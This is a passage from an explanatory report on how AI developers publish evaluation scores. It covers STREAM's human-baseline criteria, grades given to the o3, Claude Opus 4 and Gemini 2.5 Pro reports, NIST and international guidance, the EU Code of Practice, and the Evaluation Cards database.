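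The person who sets the cut-off should also have no stake in the result. The clinicians who helped place the ALT marker gained nothing when patients felt relieved, but a developer can gain a lot when a score is called "low". Reporting rules can require developers to disclose how they chose a cut-off and whether they chose it before seeing the score.

Comparison sentences are easier to carry over to AI evaluations, because they need only an accurate comparison on a suitable scale. An even simpler remedy from the hospital websites, stating which direction is better, is also easier to carry over. On the five sites that stated that lower values were better, people chose the hospital with the lowest death rate 69% of the time, compared with 53% on the other five. OpenAI's report on Astra gives an attack success rate of 8.5% on one prompt injection test and a robustness of 99.79% on another. A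 few words could tell readers that lower is better for the first number and higher is better for the second, without any agreement on what is normal.

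## STREAM and other standards for reporting AI evaluations

Several groups have tried to get developers to routinely publish context with their scores by writing standards for reporting AI evaluations. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities and details what developers should report about baselines. It builds on a checklist by one of its authors, Luca Righetti, who criticized OpenAI's biology results.

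STREAM has 28 criteria. A grader gives a model report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the model report counts, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one document. OpenAI would therefore have earned no credit for the ProtocolQA expert score that Righetti had to look up elsewhere.

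A high grade means the developer has described its evaluations well. The evaluations could still be badly designed, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

### People, scores and conditions

Five of the criteria concern baselines. Three apply when people have taken the test, and two when they haven't.

| What to report | Minimum | Extra for full credit |
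|---|---|---|
| Who the people were | Their number, qualifications and field | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| How they scored | An average or other summary | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time limit and resources, such as internet access | What motivated them, how long they spent on a question, and any problems |
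| Why nobody took the test | A brief reason | Supporting details, such as an estimated cost |
| What replaces a human baseline | Another way to interpret the score | Why that comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

McCaslin and colleagues accept two kinds of reason for omitting a human baseline. Testing people may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety. It may also be uninformative, because the tasks are trivially easy for people or because weaker models already score far above experts. In place of the baseline, a developer can use thresholds from outside experts. If its model is well behind the leading models, it can instead show that a stronger model scored higher.

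None of the five criteria requires developers to report the chance level or the ceiling. Readers can work out the chance level from the answer format, which another criterion covers, and can get some idea of the ceiling from the required account of how the developer checked the answer key. Under a separate criterion, developers report which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

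### A bare 60%, rewritten

Suppose the developer of the invented model that scored 60% in laboratory biology had published only this:

> Our model scored 60% on a test of laboratory biology.

That would earn nothing on the baseline criteria. A version that should earn full credit on all three criteria for human baselines is much longer:

> Our model scored 60% (95% confidence interval 55% to 65%) on 400 four-option questions. Twenty biologists averaged 70% (66% to 74%). We report averages to compare typical performance. All twenty have PhDs in microbiology or virology and at least five years of laboratory experience. We recruited them through two professional societies, and 16 work in the United States. Each answered 100 questions that we drew at random, whereas the model answered all 400. The biologists had four hours and could use the internet but no AI tools. We paid them $150 an hour,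 plus $100 for a score above 75%. They spent about two minutes on each question, and two appeared to rush the last 20.

These details let a reader check the comparison. The sampling error on the ten-point gap is about ±6 points, so the experts' lead is probably real. If the developer had tested only four experts with equally varied scores, the error would have been at least ±10 points, and the lead could have been due to chance.

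A developer with no human scores could write this instead:

> We did not test biologists, because recruiting and paying enough of them would have cost about $40,000. Instead, eight outside biosecurity specialists agreed before the test that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning. We think their judgement is useful because all eight have worked on biodefence or on biology tests for AI. The bands are still opinions, and we know of no evidence that links a particular score to harm.

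The two bands come from one of STREAM's examples. Both versions are complete, but for the same 60%, one puts the model clearly below experts and the other puts it in the upper half of a band that specialists find concerning. The baseline criteria don't require a developer to publish both comparisons.

### Five models, six points apart

McCaslin and colleagues also allow comparisons with other models, despite their warning that modest steps can hide a large rise. Significance tests can make that rise even harder to see. Suppose a developer's last five models scored 36%, 42%, 48%, 54% and 60% on the 400 questions. The sampling error on each six-point gain is about ±7 points, so in each of the last four reports the developer could truthfully state that the gain over the previous model was not statistically significant, even though the total rise of 24 points is far too large to be luck.

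An expert score of 70% would reveal the trend because it stays the same while the models improve, so readers would see the gap shrink from 34 points to 10. A developer without an expert score could print its first model's score in every report. Readers could then see how much the models have improved, but not what any of the scores means for risk.

### Three reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published these reports before STREAM came out, so they weren't trying to follow it, but the reports were among the most detailed available at the time.

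| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. A multiple-choice test, for example, needs no human graders.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met. Each company could therefore improve its reports by copying what another already did. No company gave an example question, fully described how it had prompted and equipped the model, or stated what results would have changed its conclusion about risk.

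All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI and Anthropic reported expert scores, but Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better than its predecessors on every chemical and biological test, but not whether its scores were good. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

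This shows well what a missing baseline can hide, but one of the six comparisons is unfair. On the virology test, the experts had to find every correct statement, while Gemini took an easier version that required picking only one answer, which makes the model look better than it was. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch in a caption, but a reader who only glances at the chart could easily miss it.

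The easier version also hid progress between two OpenAI models. In the company's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on it. When SecureBio later tested them on its recommended version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. The models may have tied because both had reached the easier test's ceiling. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the change of format may not fully explain the difference in results.

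Three reports are too few to describe the industry. The graders had also helped write STREAM, though they invited each company to dispute their judgements. The results are also out of date, since by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting thresholds based on expert scores alongside all four tests it used to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was "High" risk in biology.

### 115 human baselines

A published human score helps only if researchers measured it properly. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. That undermines many claims of "super-human" performance, which depend on such comparisons.

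McCaslin and colleagues relied on this review for several of STREAM's baseline criteria. The faults they cite from it include samples too small to give a stable average and tests that researchers shortened for human participants to save money. A shortened test may be easier or harder than the one the model took. Researchers should ideally calculate in advance how many participants they need, as they would for a medical trial.

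Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist for designing, running and reporting a human baseline. Under STREAM, a report would get full credit for frankly describing a baseline of four unmotivated volunteers. A researcher who consulted the Wei checklist before recruiting could find a better sample.

### What governments ask for

In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the guide as voluntary and mainly for technical staff. The guide's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement doesn't recommend any particular comparison. NIST had apparently not finished the guide by July, when an international document that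 builds on it still cited the initial draft.

That document comes from a network of government bodies whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. The network had published a first list of agreed practices and open questions in February, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* expands on this list for independent evaluators. It advises them to consider human or AI baselines, depending on the purpose of the test, because a baseline can show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. It adds that human scores should be statistically robust.

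The network's guide is weaker than STREAM on baselines because it doesn't require evaluators without a human baseline to explain why they lack one and supply another comparison. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it and still publish a score of 10% with no reference point.

The guide also recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on one set of questions, typically 70% to 80% of the test, and use the rest for the final score. This stops them from raising a score by fitting the prompts to the questions that count, but it makes comparisons less precise. A 400-question test would have only 80 to 120 questions left for the final score, and the sampling error on a score of 60% would rise from about ±5 points to between ±9 and ±11. The guide calls the split a rule of thumb and says that a very large test doesn't need such a big share for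 tuning.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the network's guide, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that a result reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test, and external validity means that the result holds in real conditions.

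None of these three requirements by itself obliges developers to publish a human baseline, so a developer could run a sound, repeatable test and still report a score that few people can interpret. External validity does give developers a reason to make comparisons, because it is hard to argue that a biology score predicts what a novice could do in a laboratory without knowing what novices can already do there.

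### Collecting the scores that already exist

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers information that is already public, whereas STREAM gives developers more to write. It combines results from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and community database for evaluation results, with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. Its site covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

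For each result, the site shows whether the source gives the settings needed to repeat the test, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the score, and whether the score differs in other sources or under other settings. It flags differences of more than 5%, so if the database held both scores for GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, 58.29 and 45.34, a reader who looked up either one would see a warning. The site also traces a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the advanced section of a test called MATH-500.

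None of these four checks is specifically about human baselines, though the wider framework includes baselines among the things an evaluator should settle before running a test. The site is therefore more useful for finding conflicts between two scores than for deciding whether either score is good.

Conflicts are hard to find because 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark have results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues found disagreements in 7.2% of the pairings that more than one party reported, and in 51.9% of the 181 groups of results in which different organisations reported on the same metric. A reader who saw only the second figure, which is among the paper's headline findings, would think that a second test contradicts the first about half the time. The first figure alone would make such conflicts seem rare. The 5% threshold for counting a disagreement also ignores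 sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance.

The median benchmark had a documentation completeness score of 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields on the site's form. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database, so the median partly reflects what the site's software had collected. Some benchmark makers may have published the missing information where the software didn't search, so Reuel and colleagues probably go too far in attributing the gaps to the public record itself.

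### Cost, secrecy, flattery and age

Developers have some good reasons to resist a compulsory human baseline. The most obvious is cost, but a leading AI company can easily afford the baseline described in one of STREAM's sample texts. Its 15 experts had up to eight hours each and earned $200 an hour, which comes to at most $24,000 before bonuses. The company can also reuse the scores for later models as long as the test doesn't change. Google DeepMind could have copied its missing expert scores from published papers.

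Cost is a much better excuse for small independent evaluators, and the network's guide does not specify which practices they should prioritize. It is also a good excuse for very long tasks, such as those that would take a person 200 hours. STREAM's exemption suits these cases, provided the developer explains the cost and offers another comparison.

Some information is too sensitive to publish, but an attacker would learn almost nothing from the average score of 15 biologists, though the questions might be more useful. STREAM lets developers redact or withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, which is better than trusting the developer alone. Legal restrictions are harder to work around. In one of STREAM's examples, export controls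 on a test's contents mean that approval to recruit participants would take 6 to 12 months, by which time the developer might have released another model.

STREAM does less to stop developers from choosing flattering comparisons. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer may prefer a very high human baseline because it makes the model look less worrying. The invented model's developer could compare it with either the experts or the novices, and would earn the same credit under STREAM for fully describing whichever group it chose.

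This would be harder if developers chose the comparison before the test and registered it with an outsider. STREAM encourages them to do so, but its criterion on thresholds requires them only to state whether they set the thresholds before or after the test. A developer could set them afterwards and still earn full credit by saying so.

Baselines can also become outdated. Human scores change more slowly than the scores of the best models, which is one reason McCaslin and colleagues prefer them. However, experts increasingly work with AI, while those in STREAM's sample text could use the internet but not AI tools. Such a score still shows what people can do without AI, but it may become a poor guide to how specialists actually work.

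The exemption for models that have far surpassed experts is a bigger weakness. It lets a developer drop the human baseline just when the model's abilities have become most worrying. If the developer then compares each model only with the last, ratcheting could start again. Developers could keep the overall rise visible by adding one line with the old expert score and its date.

### Testing the standards on readers

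McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two model reports using a late draft of STREAM, then clarified the wording in response to the graders' feedback. The exercise helped them check whether graders would apply the criteria consistently, but it didn't test whether readers of a better report judge the model's risk more accurately.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff, who were generally positive about Evaluation Cards. One said it was "huge" how much time the site saved. A systematic usability study is still to come. NIST invited comments on its draft from people who rely on evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists, but comments show what people want from a report, not how they would read one. None of these groups appears to have tested experimentally whether its standard reduces misreading.

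People liking a format is weak evidence that they understand it better. They liked the concern marker on laboratory results about as much as less effective displays. More information doesn't always help either, and it didn't when people saw two ranges for one blood sugar result. The rewritten report on the invented model is more than ten times as long as the original sentence, and a hurried reader might still remember only "60%".

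Gemini 2.5 Pro's results would suit an experiment, once the virology comparison used the same version of the test for the model and the experts. Researchers could show one group of readers the original chart, a second group the chart with expert scores, and a third group everything STREAM requires. Half of each group would see much lower scores for the model. Each reader would then judge how the model compares with a specialist. Their answers would show whether the added information helps people tell a strong result from a weak one or just makes them more worried about both.
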